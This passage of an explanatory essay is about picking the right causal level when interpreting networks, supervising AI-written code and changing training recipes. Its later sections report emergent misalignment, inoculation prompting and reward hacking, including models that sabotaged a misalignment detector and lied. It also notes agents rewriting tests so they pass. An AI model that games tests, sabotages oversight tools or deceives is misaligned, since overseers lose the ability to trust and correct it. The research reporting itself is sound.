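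They have good reasons for not using natural frequencies, which would make a light switch's power over a bulb depend on how often the people in the house use it. But they admit that treating every possibility as equally likely can be absurd. If a friend forgets to water your plant and it dies, the Queen of England's failure to water it would count just as much as your friend's.

The reply shows that many measures give coarse causes higher scores, but not all of these scores measure control. One measure is the probability of an effect with the cause minus its probability without the cause. In the original four-state system, the probability of being in A at the next step is 1 after state 1 and 2/3 after one of the other states chosen at random, a difference of 1/3. With macro-state A as the cause, the difference is 1. State 1 scores lower because states 2 and 3 would have had the same effect,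 just as a crimson target would have made Sophie peck as well as a scarlet one. That is a reason to describe the cause as A, but setting A doesn't give a person any control that she would lack if she set the micro-states directly.

The best-scoring scale can also depend on whether a researcher scores each variable separately or adds up the scores of all the variables. Chen's (2025) preprint *A Law of Emergence* calculates effective information for a simulated magnet on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, divided into square blocks. The score per block rises from 0.03 bits for single cells to 1.46 for blocks 16 cells wide, then falls to 1.08 for blocks 32 wide. Chen concludes that causal power peaks at a middle scale. But the grid contains 1,024 blocks of width 2 and only 16 of width 16. Multiplying each score by the number of blocks gives about 200 bits at width 2 and about 23 at width 16, which moves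 the peak almost to the finest scale.

### Neural networks and unrestricted maps

Researchers who study neural networks usually start with an algorithm that the network might be using and look for its variables inside the network. The network's internal state is a long list of numbers, and researchers train an alignment map to re-express it so that some of the new numbers correspond to the algorithm's variables. They then test the match by swapping those values between runs and measuring interchange intervention accuracy.

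Most researchers use only linear maps, such as rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without some such restriction the test means nothing. Under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task, with perfect accuracy. The assumptions are:

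- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as all strings of text can.
- At every layer of the network, different inputs produce different internal states.
- At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The algorithm's steps can be laid out in the same order as the network's layers.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The small network that outputs the larger of two numbers illustrates why. An algorithm that compares the inputs and picks the larger failed the test for changes to the comparison. But the inputs can be computed exactly from the values of the network's three units. An unrestricted map can therefore recover the inputs 5 and 3, calculate that the algorithm would output 3 if someone set the comparison to "x2 is larger", and translate that change into any state that makes the network output 3, such as unit values of 1, 1 and 4 (the output is half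 their sum). With enough such entries, the map passes every test, even though the comparison happens only in the map and not in the network.

Proving that such a map exists doesn't guarantee that anyone could find it from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. One task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". The proposed algorithm works out the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose one. The researchers tested it on Pythia, a family of openly available language models. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. With a complex non-linear map, however, the algorithm perfectly matched models of every size while their weights were still random. The theorem doesn't cover these untrained models, because they can't do the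 task.

For the 410-million-parameter model, the most complex non-linear map gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training. Accuracy with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to perfect only at the end. The linear result is therefore some evidence about what the model learned, unlike the non-linear one. But on a simpler task about whether pairs of numbers are equal, accuracy for one algorithm stayed at about 50% even with the non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the map being too small.

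A high score is evidence about a network only to the extent that the map couldn't have produced it alone. The Causal Abstraction Error has the same limitation, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be, and a linear map may miss information that a network stores non-linearly. A researcher can still choose the kind of map before seeing any results and run the same search on an untrained network of the same shape. If both networks score 95%, she has learned nothing about training. If the trained one scores 95% and the untrained one 50%, most of the score reflects something the network learned.

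### Circuits judged by components and by connections

Another kind of search looks for a circuit, a small part of a network that can perform a particular task without the rest. The network consists of components, such as attention heads (which move information between positions in the text), and the connections between them. A program removes the connections one at a time and restores only those whose removal noticeably changes the output.

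Researchers often call the result "the" circuit for a task. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether it is unique. They used a task in which the model is given a sequence such as A B C D, then unrelated words, then A B C again, and must predict D. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixture, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

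The circuits for rare and common words had different connections, but this probably doesn't mean that the models copy rare words differently. Connections that appeared in the circuits for only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. Circuits from repeated runs on the same band also differed, because the search returned one of many interchangeable circuits each time. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's test data.

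Whether a researcher would notice this depends on how closely she tests the circuit. The usual method tests by component, leaving all of a component's outgoing connections working if the circuit contains any of them. The stricter method leaves only the connections in the circuit working. Makou and colleagues applied both methods to the shared core, the connections that appeared in the circuits for all five conditions.

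| What the tester keeps | Accuracy of the shared core, across the five models |
| --- | --- |
| Every outgoing connection of the core's components | 0.51 to 0.99 |
| Only the core's own connections | 0.12 to 0.62 |

The gap was widest in the largest model, at 0.85. Most of the accuracy came from connections the search had not selected, but someone who tested that model only by component would think the shared core was almost the whole mechanism and have little reason to look for alternatives.

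Makou and colleagues checked that their method could detect real differences, since otherwise their negative result about rare and common words would mean little. They trained small networks to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on the prompt's first symbol. In six networks, disabling components directly confirmed that the two rules used different parts. In these networks, the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other, and on average made performance on it slightly worse. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found circuits that differed in structure but transferred well. Neither study rules out differences at a finer level than connections, such as in the separate features that a single component may carry.

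Individual connections varied from run to run, but a coarser description of the mechanism was stable. Language models often copy in two steps. One attention head records which word came before each word, and a later head finds where the current word appeared earlier and copies what followed it. The connections that implement these steps were mostly in the shared core. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the shared core lacked. To decide which connections to rely on, a researcher can therefore run the search several times and keep the ones that most runs select.

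### A chip whose levels are known

In a brain or a neural network, nobody can look up the right variables to check whether a search has found them. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) therefore applied neuroscientists' methods to a system that engineers designed and understand completely. They used a simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip on which Méloux and colleagues later tested their metrics. Its levels are well known. Transistors form logic gates, gates form units such as adders and registers, and those units carry out a program's instructions. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

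In one method, modeled on studies of brain damage, Jonas and Kording disabled each of the chip's roughly 3,500 transistors in turn and checked whether each game would still start. Nearly half of the transistors made no difference to any game, and a similar number were necessary for all three. Some were necessary for only one game, but running that game was not their function. Each transistor helps to do something simple, such as adding two digits, and a game fails without it if the game depends on that operation. A researcher who didn't know this could easily have concluded that some transistors were specialized for Donkey Kong.

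Disabling a transistor is a valid intervention, and it had a definite effect on each game. But it would be a mistake to describe the cause by the game it affected, because a fourth program that used the same operation would also have failed. Whether a game starts is also a very coarse outcome, since a fault in either an adder or a register can prevent it.

Other methods found real patterns that were no more informative. The activity of some transistors was related to the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel, although they had no direct role in drawing it. Summarizing the activity of all the transistors with a few variables did pick out the chip's clock and its memory read-write signal. But none of the methods recovered the hierarchy of gates, units and instructions. Jonas and Kording could tell what was missing only because they already had the chip's design.

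## Choosing the level for a change to AI-built software

Someone who supervises AI-built software knows its levels in advance and can read any line, unlike a researcher studying a brain. But she can't find out what every line does, so for each change she has to decide how far down to look.

### A procedure for one change

The tests for a good causal variable combine into a procedure with four steps:

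1. List the outcomes that must not break.
2. State the change the way someone will carry it out.
3. For each outcome, ask whether two implementations that both fit the statement could differ on it. If they could, restate the change one level finer and ask again.
4. Stop when no two implementations could differ on anything in the list.

The list of outcomes comes first because a description can be detailed enough for one outcome and too coarse for another. Total cache size, for example, is detailed enough for the bill but too coarse for latency. The list should include things that nobody intends to change, such as the billing records.

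The statement has to describe an action, not just an outcome such as "make checkout faster". If an agent will rewrite a function rather than just set a value, the statement should name the function, because any code that calls it may behave differently.

Comparing two implementations on every outcome on the list tests whether an intervention is ambiguous. The engineer can stop adding detail as soon as the two agree, which keeps the description proportional. She can leave the rest to the agent because it makes no difference to anything she has said she cares about.

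### Cutting retry time from 30 seconds to 10

Suppose a shop's checkout service sends payments to an outside company. The service tries each payment up to three times, stopping if an attempt succeeds, and each attempt can take up to 10 seconds. A customer can therefore wait 30 seconds to learn that a payment has failed, so a manager asks an AI agent to cut total retry time to 10 seconds. She lists three outcomes: no customer waits longer than 10 seconds, at most 1 payment in 200 fails, and nobody pays twice.

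A single attempt fails 10% of the time. The agent could do what she asked in at least three ways.

| Implementation | Longest wait | Payments that fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt of up to 10 seconds | 10 s | 10% |
| Three attempts of up to 3⅓ seconds each | 10 s | 0.1% |
| Up to three attempts, with everything cut off after 10 seconds | 10 s | 0.1% if failed attempts end at once, 10% if they hang |

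The wait is the same in every row, so the manager's description is detailed enough for that outcome, but it is too coarse for reliability. With three attempts, a payment fails only if all three do, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With one attempt, 10% of payments fail, which is twenty times her limit. She has to go one level finer and specify the number of attempts and the time limit for each.

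The 0.1% figure assumes that attempts fail independently and that an attempt is as likely to succeed in 3⅓ seconds as in 10. If half of the failures instead come from outages at the payment company that last several minutes, the 5% of payments that arrive during an outage will fail on all three attempts, and the overall failure rate will be about 5%. If the shorter time limit cuts off enough slow successes to raise the failure rate of one attempt to 20%, all three attempts will fail 0.8% of the time, which is also over her limit.

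Both assumptions are about the payment company, so the manager can't check them by reading the checkout code. She needs records of real attempts that show how long the successful ones took and how often one failure followed another. If short outages are common, the pause between attempts matters too, and she should add it to the description.

The requirement that nobody pays twice means she needs a more detailed level of description. An attempt that times out may already have charged the customer's card, and the next attempt would then charge it again. The service can prevent this by sending the same reference number with every attempt, so that the payment company recognizes a repeat. Two implementations with the same number of attempts and the same time limits can differ in whether they do this, so the description has to include it.

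After that she can stop, because the three outcomes don't depend on whether the agent writes the retries as a loop or uses an existing library, or on what it names the variables. Her final description is one sentence, although the code might be a hundred lines.

A person may not think of every way implementations could differ. Since agents write code quickly, she can ask for several implementations of the same description and test them all against her list. If two of them differ on an outcome, the description is too coarse. If they agree, she has learned less, because one agent may make the same choice every time. She also needs enough trials. Thirty simulated payments would probably expose the version that makes a single attempt, but she would need about 600 without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is within her limit of 1 in 200. If the simulated payment company fails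 at random 10% of the time, the test relies on the assumption that failures are independent.

### What a change can reach and what it alters

Changing even one number can have effects far from the line that contains it. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a timeout in a configuration file. Changing it may affect a database connection pool, a load balancer and a circuit breaker (a component that stops calls to a failing service), each in a different module. The manager in the retry example knows exactly what she is changing, but she also has to know whether the change can affect something else on her list.

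Software engineers have long studied a narrower version of this problem, called regression test selection. After a change, a tool runs only the tests that the change could affect, so it has to track which code each test depends on. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) describes how researchers have done this at different levels. Gligoric and colleagues (2015) recorded which files each test uses. Legunsen and colleagues (2016) found that tracking dependencies between classes gave good precision, and a tool called Chianti traced calls between individual methods. A file-level tool reruns a test when someone edits any function in a file the test uses, even a function the test never calls. This waste is usually tolerable, since an unnecessary run only uses computer time, and failing to run a test that the change broke is worse.

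False alarms waste more time when a person has to investigate each one. AI coding agents keep notes about a codebase, and some of the notes become false when the code changes. In *Impact Is Not Invalidation*, Anand (2026) wanted to predict which ones, and measured how many false alarms there are at different levels.

In the benchmark, a claim about the code is a test that passed before a commit (a recorded set of changes). The commit falsifies the claim if the same test fails on the new code. Anand first looked for tests that a commit had broken and developers had not updated, but found none among 1,005 candidates. Well-run projects refuse commits that leave a test failing, so a developer who changes what the code does also updates the test in the same commit. Anand therefore ran the old versions of the tests on the new code. This produced 10,369 claims from open-source Python libraries,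 and commits had falsified 184 of the claims.

The main comparison uses 604 of the claims, chosen so that a quarter of them (151) were false after the commit. Precision is the share of flagged claims that were false, and recall is the share of false claims that a method flagged. Flagging every claim would give a precision of 0.25 and a recall of 1.

| Level | A method flags a claim if | Precision | Recall |
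| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File | the test imports a module that the commit changed | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Symbol | the commit changed the definition of a function or class that the test refers to | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Test coverage | a recorded run shows that the test executes the changed lines | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| Whole commit | a language model judges that the commit changes existing behaviour | 0.29 | 0.69 |
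| The claim itself | a language model judges that the commit could make this claim false | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Describing the change more finely helps up to a point. Going from files to symbols nearly doubles precision. Going from symbols to the lines that a test executes catches many more false claims but hardly improves precision, because most tests that run the changed lines still pass. Among the claims it could track, the coverage tool caught every one that the commit had falsified, but only 41% of the claims it flagged were false.

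One commit in the benchmark removed a check from the function nth_combination. Asked whether the commit preserved existing behaviour, a language model correctly answered that it did not. But the recorded claim was about a different function, all_equal, which the commit didn't touch, and the claim was still true. The same model also answered correctly when Anand asked it about the claim.

Showing the model the claim barely improved precision when the question stayed the same. Anand gave the model both the claim and the commit but asked only whether the commit preserved behaviour. Precision rose from 0.29 to 0.30, against 0.79 for the question about the claim. Across five models that differed in price by a factor of about 40, precision ranged from 0.29 to 0.33 for the question about the commit and from 0.71 to 0.97 for the question about the claim. This supports putting the list of outcomes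 first. For a reviewer, human or AI, "After this change, could a customer pay twice?" is a much better question than "Is this change safe?"

However, an engineer should not rely on the answers alone. Asking about the claim missed 28% of the false claims. Commits also falsify far fewer claims in practice than in the test set. At the 1.8% rate Anand found while collecting the claims, the precision of asking about the claim drops from 0.79 to 0.17, so five out of six warnings would be false alarms. The coverage tool's precision drops to 0.04. Even 1.8% is probably too high, because Anand deliberately picked commits in which developers had deleted parts of tests. Before that selection, the rate was 0.36%, at which asking about the claim would also have a precision of about 0.04.

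The claims were also unusually exact. When Anand rewrote them as ordinary sentences, as most people would write a list of outcomes, precision fell to 0.71 and recall to 0.67. All the libraries are in Python and none is large. Two of them supplied 84 of the 151 false claims, but the gap between asking about the claim and checking symbols remained large when Anand left out either library. Running a test, where one exists, is more reliable than any of these predictions, so the predictions are most useful for outcomes that nobody has written a test for.

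### How much detail to give an agent

The agent that makes the change also needs to know what the change might affect. Alonso and colleagues gave an agent this information at the level of files. A program analyses a project and writes a text file that lists, for each source file, the tests that a change to it might break. The agent looks up the files it has edited, runs the tests listed for them and fixes what it broke.

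The researchers tried this on 100 real bug reports. Without the map, the agent's patches broke 6.08% of the tests that had previously passed (562 tests), and with it they broke 1.82% (155). When the researchers instead told the agent to write tests first, without saying which existing tests to check, its patches broke 9.94%, more than when it had neither the map nor that instruction.

The percentages overstate how certain the benefit is, because two bug reports account for 390 of the 407 fewer broken tests. On one, the agent broke all 322 tests without the map and 12 with it. On the other, it broke all 80 without the map and submitted no patch with it. The map may have prevented a few large failures, but the share of patches that broke at least one test was about the same, 30% without the map and 33% with it.

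Lin and colleagues varied the level of detail in comments they added to the code of open-source projects, then asked an agent to find the functions that had to change to fix a reported bug. The basic comments list which functions call which others, along with similar links between classes and files. The detailed comments also list the settings, constants and data that each function uses. The table shows how often the agent's first five suggestions included every function that needed changing.

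| Comments in the code | 274 bug reports | 500 bug reports, mostly larger projects | Extra input for the agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.2% | 61.9% | – |
| Basic | 85.4% | 63.1% | 9 to 10% |
| Detailed | 85.4% | 62.9% | 14 to 31% |

The basic comments helped a little, and on average the extra detail gave the agents more to read without improving their results. But it did let them succeed on 3 tasks in the smaller set and 15 in the larger one that they otherwise failed. In these tasks, a value passes through several steps before it causes the bug. The timeout that affects three modules is a hidden dependency of this kind. These results suggest starting with a coarse description and adding detail about settings and data only where there is reason to suspect such a link. The agents only had to find the right code, though, which is easier than predicting what a change to it will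 do.

Comparing success rates at different levels can be misleading. In *Revisiting Method-Level Change Prediction*, Sugimori and Hayashi (2025) predicted which parts of 15 Java projects developers would change most often before the next release. Predictions about classes were more accurate than predictions about methods when they scored each at its own level. When they scored both by method, the method predictions did better, by a median of 0.26 in accuracy. A prediction about a thousand-line class is easier to get right, but it leaves the developer with a thousand lines to search. Someone choosing between file-level and function-level warnings should score both at the level where she will act on them.

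### What people know about code an AI wrote for them

Experiments with people have mostly compared ways of producing code. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) recruited 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one small Java program by hand, produced another with a chatbot, and only read the task description for a third. The researchers then planted four bugs in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task. Typical bugs were off-by-one numbers and reversed conditions. Participants could read the task descriptions while they looked for the bugs.

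| Code | Bugs found | Average time spent looking | Estimated time per bug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Produced with the chatbot | 80% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

The chatbot saved participants about ten minutes of programming on average but added about thirty seconds when they looked for bugs. They missed 20% of bugs in chatbot code and 11.5% in handwritten code, and a missed bug in a real service could take up far more time than the ten minutes saved. The difference in time per bug between handwritten and chatbot code was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043). Participants who relied on the chatbot more, by using more of its lines and by copying more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each bug.

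The advantage of handwritten code came partly from memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the bugs in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the chatbot's code. Remembering the original helps someone notice that a line has changed, but it may not help them predict what changing another line would do. Participants were only partly aware of the difference. Of the 33 who rated their understanding, 18 rated the two programs the same and 12 rated the handwritten one higher.

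The results for unseen code are relevant to whether it is enough to know what code is for. These participants had read a description of the intended behaviour and could read the code, but they still missed a third of the bugs. Of the places they marked as bugs, 13% were not bugs, compared with about 3% for the other two programs. However, each program was a single method, and every bug was in a single line or condition. The experiment therefore shows how well people understand code line by line, but not whether they understand how the parts of a large system affect one another.

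Other studies are closer to how people now work with agents. According to Oertel and colleagues, Balepur and colleagues had 54 students build a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot. The students who used the agent scored substantially lower on questions about what was in their code and what it was for. If that holds for professionals, people who delegate more may lose track of the code's purpose as well as its details, so they could not rely on knowing the purpose when they don't know the details.

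Oertel and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chou and colleagues with 16 developers, in which a graph of an agent-built project shifted their understanding towards the relationships between its components. This comes closest to changing the level at which people understand a program, but it doesn't show that the developers could better predict the effects of a change. None of these researchers gave people descriptions of the same AI-written program at different levels and compared how safely they changed it. Lin and colleagues varied the level, but for AI agents rather than people.

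### Understanding that a team shares

No developer understands all of a large system, so the right level for one person depends partly on what her colleagues know. Storey (2026) argues in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* that a team needs enough shared understanding to change its software safely, though no single member needs all of it. She calls the loss of this understanding cognitive debt. One of her student teams had been adding features quickly, and in week eight it found that simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when she talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

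One warning sign that Storey lists is a direct test of causal knowledge: a team member makes a change and gets different results from those expected. Teams could track this by writing down the expected effect of each change on each listed outcome before making it. The share of wrong predictions in each module would show where the team's understanding is too coarse. Storey doesn't propose such a record, and nobody in these studies has tried one.

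She also describes intent debt, which is the loss of written goals, constraints and reasons. For example, a limit on response time or a privacy rule may exist only in a few people's heads until they forget it. This threatens the first step of the procedure, because a team can't list an outcome that nobody remembers. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build coding agents. One said he sometimes has to ask a colleague why code is written a certain way, which the agent can't do. An agent working from the code alone could therefore break a rule that is missing from both the code and the list.

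### Interfaces and intent, or the code itself

Practitioners disagree about how low a level people need to be able to work at. On one view, people can work at the level of interfaces and intent, knowing what each part is supposed to do and why, and leave the rest to AI. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed compares AI to compilers, which turn source code into machine instructions. People once insisted on checking those instructions, but most have since stopped. The same person would keep the specifications and tests and have an AI regenerate the code whenever necessary, instead of maintaining a particular version.

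*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reports related views from among 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners. One writer considers not knowing a system's design more serious than not knowing its implementation. Another writes the function signatures, types and interfaces and has the AI fill in the bodies.

Others think that someone must be able to work at the level of the code. One of the same 76 sources recommends that at least one person fully understand each AI-generated change before it goes into production. Another contrasts an incident that takes ten minutes to fix when somebody understands the system with a four-hour investigation when nobody does. A developer interviewed by Lyu and colleagues described accepting working code that he didn't understand and later not knowing how to begin restructuring it.

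Lyu and colleagues also surveyed 80 people who build coding agents. Only 54% rated handing maintenance of poorly understood code back to AI as effective, the lowest figure for any practice in the survey. 67% gave that rating to keeping the specifications and regenerating the code. These ratings are opinions, and the respondents may not have tried the practices. Tavantzis and colleagues don't count how many practitioners hold each view.

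A programmer can ignore machine code because a compiler follows fixed rules, so the source code determines what the program will output. The source code is therefore a valid summary of the machine code for the outcomes programmers usually care about. Some programmers still read the machine code when they care about something the rules leave open, such as the exact time an operation takes.

An instruction in ordinary language determines much less. "Cut total retry time to 10 seconds" fits implementations that fail 10% of the time and others that fail 0.1% of the time. An agent that regenerates the code from such a specification chooses a new implementation each time, so reliability may change even when the specification doesn't. The proposal to keep only specifications and tests is sound for the outcomes they determine, and the procedure can identify those outcomes. For the outcomes on the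 manager's list, it would be safe to regenerate the code from a specification that included the number of attempts, the time limits and the reference number.

The list will sometimes be incomplete, and this is the best reason to keep the ability to examine the implementation. When something breaks that nobody had thought to list, someone has to find the code that caused it and understand that code while the service is failing, though she doesn't need to have known every line beforehand. In the bug-finding experiment, people took about twice as long to find each bug in code they had never seen as in code they had produced with a chatbot, and those programs were only one method long.

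How much of this ability a team should keep depends on how much harm a surprise could do. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues says people should keep firm control of authentication, payments, data deletion and database migrations (changes to how a database is organized). Another would accept a shallower understanding of a prototype that the team will soon throw away. If a payment service charges customers twice, the damage may be hard to undo, so the manager would want a colleague who can read the retry code, even though her own description of it is one sentence long.

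### Changes too large to read

Some changes are so big that the supervisor has little choice about the level at which she checks them. One person told Lyu and colleagues that a week's commits used to contain a few hundred lines and now contain 10,000 or 20,000, and that people have started to give up on reading them. Another described giving a bug to an AI to analyse and fix, and then running the regression tests. He checks the change only at the level of test results.

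Passing tests shows that a change preserved the outcomes the tests cover, for the inputs they use. It is no evidence about anything else on the list, and Lyu and colleagues report that their interviewees worry about this. Teams end up treating existing tests as the standard, even though some are out of date and few cover properties such as security or ease of maintenance.

If an agent edits the tests along with the code, all the tests may pass because the agent has rewritten the ones that would have failed. Rewriting a test is sometimes right, since a deliberate change in behaviour calls for a new test. But a supervisor who sees only that all the tests pass can't tell a deliberate change from an accidental one.

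She can use Anand's method for building the benchmark. After the agent finishes, she restores the old versions of all the tests, runs them on the new code and reads the ones that fail. Each failure is something that used to be true of the software and no longer is. In the libraries Anand studied, fewer than 1 claim in 50 failed, even among commits chosen for having deleted parts of tests. For a change of 20,000 lines, the list of failures might be short enough for a person to check whether anybody intended each one.

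This works only if the old tests can still run. If the agent has renamed functions or moved to another programming language, many old tests will fail even if the software behaves the same. Tests that use the software only from outside, for example by sending a payment and checking the result, are much more likely to keep working than tests of individual functions. A team that expects agents to rewrite its code should therefore test its listed outcomes at the level of the service.

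## Choosing the level for a change to a training system

An engineer can compare two versions of a payment service in an afternoon by running them side by side. To compare two versions of a training recipe, a developer has to train a model with each, perhaps several times, and then look for differences in behaviour that nobody anticipated. Someone who approves changes to a recipe therefore relies heavily on descriptions of those changes, and some descriptions predict the effect on the trained model much better than others.

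### Learning rate, batch size and gradient noise

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic method for training a neural network. At each update, the program picks a random batch of training examples, finds the small change to the weights that would most reduce the network's errors on them, and changes the weights in that direction. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Random batches make each step noisy, and a moderate amount of noise tends to make the trained network better on examples it has not seen.

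*A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) gives a formula for the scale of this noise, where ε is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size:

g = ε·(N/B − 1) ≈ ε·N/B

With 50,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 100, g is 49.9. Doubling both the learning rate and the batch size gives 49.8. So g is a macro-variable that many pairs of settings can produce, and for a fixed dataset it depends almost entirely on the ratio of learning rate to batch size, ε/B. If g is what matters, the best batch size should grow in proportion to the learning rate, and experiments in the same paper found that it did. *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) reports that scaling both settings together left training approximately the same across a range of networks and datasets.

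A small calculation shows why the ratio works and when it stops working. Suppose a network has one weight w, the best value of w is 0, and the loss is w²/2. Each update subtracts ε·(w + noise) from w, and the noise has variance 100/B. If V is the variance of w before an update, the variance afterwards is (1 − ε)²·V + 100·ε²/B. Once training settles, the two are equal, which gives

V = (ε/B)·100/(2 − ε).

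For small ε, the last factor is close to 50, and V depends only on the ratio. The ratio is 0.01 in every row of the table.

| Learning rate | Batch size | How widely the weight varies (V) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 1.8 | 180 | 5 |
| 2 | 200 | grows without limit |

The first two rows are nearly interchangeable. In the last two, the ratio is the same but the steps are so long that they overshoot.

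Real networks behave similarly. According to *The Effect of Network Width on Stochastic Gradient Descent and Generalization* (2019), the noise scale alone controls training only if the learning rate is small enough, but the best learning rate usually is small enough at typical batch sizes, up to about 1,000 on the image collection ImageNet. *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) reports an experiment beyond that range, in which researchers trained an image classifier for 9,725 updates at different batch sizes. Even with the best learning rate they found for each size, accuracy on new images fell from 94.9% with batches of 2,048 to 92.5% with batches of 16,384. *Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (Ziyin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) derives a more general formula, which also explains why the simple ratio fails at very small batch sizes.

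If noise itself is the cause, changing it in another way should have a similar effect. Mori and Ueda (2020), in *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, raised the noise without changing the learning rate or the batch size, and the networks did better on new data. But large batches with added noise did even better than small batches, so "more noise" predicts the direction of the effect more reliably than its size.

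The ratio is also an adequate summary for only some outcomes. In the 2020 experiments, the researchers trained the classifier 128 times longer at a batch size of 64. The learning rate that gave the best accuracy on new images fell by a factor of 2, while the rate that gave the lowest error on the training images fell by a factor of 16. Most of these results also come from SGD. Developers usually train language models with methods such as Adam, which rescales the updates to each weight separately, so they would have to test the ratio again before relying on it.

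Someone approving a change to these settings can therefore accept "we doubled both, so the noise is the same" if both values are in a range the team has already tested. Outside that range, she needs to know the two values.

### The same insecure code with different requests

The share of insecure code in a dataset is a much worse summary. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models, training them further on a narrow set of conversations in which an AI assistant supplies code with security holes. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and harmful answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an openly available coding model.

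Betley and colleagues also trained models on control data. Secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did insecure code that the user had asked for as teaching material. As the second control shows, a dataset with a lot of insecure code can produce a broadly misaligned model or not, depending on the conversation around the code. The amount of insecure code is therefore an ambiguous cause of broad misalignment, as total cholesterol is of heart disease, and measuring it more accurately would not remove the ambiguity.

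The natural repair is to split the variable by whether the user asked for insecure code, but the effect also depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the system prompt, fine-tuned models on the same kind of insecure code, and removed the instruction before testing. The resulting models very rarely showed the broad misalignment in ordinary use.

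They had still learned something, as the researchers found by testing them with other system prompts.

| System prompt during testing | Broad misalignment in the inoculated models |
| --- | --- |
| None, or "You are a helpful, honest, and harmless assistant." | Absent |
| "You are malicious." or "You are evil." | Easy to elicit |
| "You write insecure code." or "You write secure code." | Appeared to some degree |

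The last row is the most awkward for a developer because an ordinary customer could easily write "You write secure code" in a system prompt. If the approver's list of outcomes contains only "misaligned answers with no system prompt", the approver will pass the recipe. The outcome has to include the conditions under which people will use the model.

### Predicting a training effect before training

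*Inoculation Prompting: Instructing LLMs to misbehave at train-time improves test-time alignment* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, proposes predicting such effects from how strongly the training prompt alone produces the behaviour. The idea is that training moves a model from what it already does under that prompt towards what the training signal favours. If the prompt already produces the behaviour, training has little left to change.

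Suppose graders score how brief a model's replies are from 0 to 10, the training signal favours a score of 8, and half of any change made under a special prompt carries over to ordinary prompts.

| Prompt during training | Score before training, under that prompt | Change under that prompt | Change under ordinary prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 2 | +6 | +6 |
| "Be brief" | 8 | 0 | 0 |
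| "Be as brief as you possibly can" | 10 | −2 | −1 |

In the last row, the prompt overshoots, and training makes the model slightly less brief than it was before. The researchers observed a similar case, which they call overinoculation.

The experiment testing the theory used 3,372 instructions, half for training and half for evaluation. In one version, the training signal favoured replies that were both playful and brief, and the goal was to make the model playful but not brief. When the training prompts included a request for brief replies, the model gained almost as much playfulness as it would have from ordinary training, and almost none of the brevity. How strongly a prompt brought out a trait in the untrained model predicted how much training would change that trait.

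This kind of macro-variable is useful because a developer can measure it by prompting the model she already has, without a training run. Descriptions of the data alone were not enough because the predictive quantity is the gap between the data and the current model's behaviour under the training prompt. The same dataset can therefore affect two models differently. The evidence is thin, however, because the experiments covered only mild traits in a toy setting. The prediction also needs the carried-over share to be roughly constant, which the researchers identify as their strongest assumption.

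### Cheating on programming tasks

Reward hacking means getting a high score in reinforcement learning without doing the task, for example by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which models learned to reward hack in the company's real training environments and then behaved badly elsewhere. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a model that deliberately wrote a weak tool for detecting misalignment when researchers asked it to help with code for the study. Models that learned to hack despite strict instructions not to were more likely to sabotage and lie, while hacking that the prompt permitted led to less bad behaviour elsewhere, which fits the account of inoculation above.

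If the wording has this effect, an approver who reads "we added a line forbidding hacks" and assumes the change is an improvement may be wrong. The line helps if it stops the hacking, but it may make things worse if the hacking continues.

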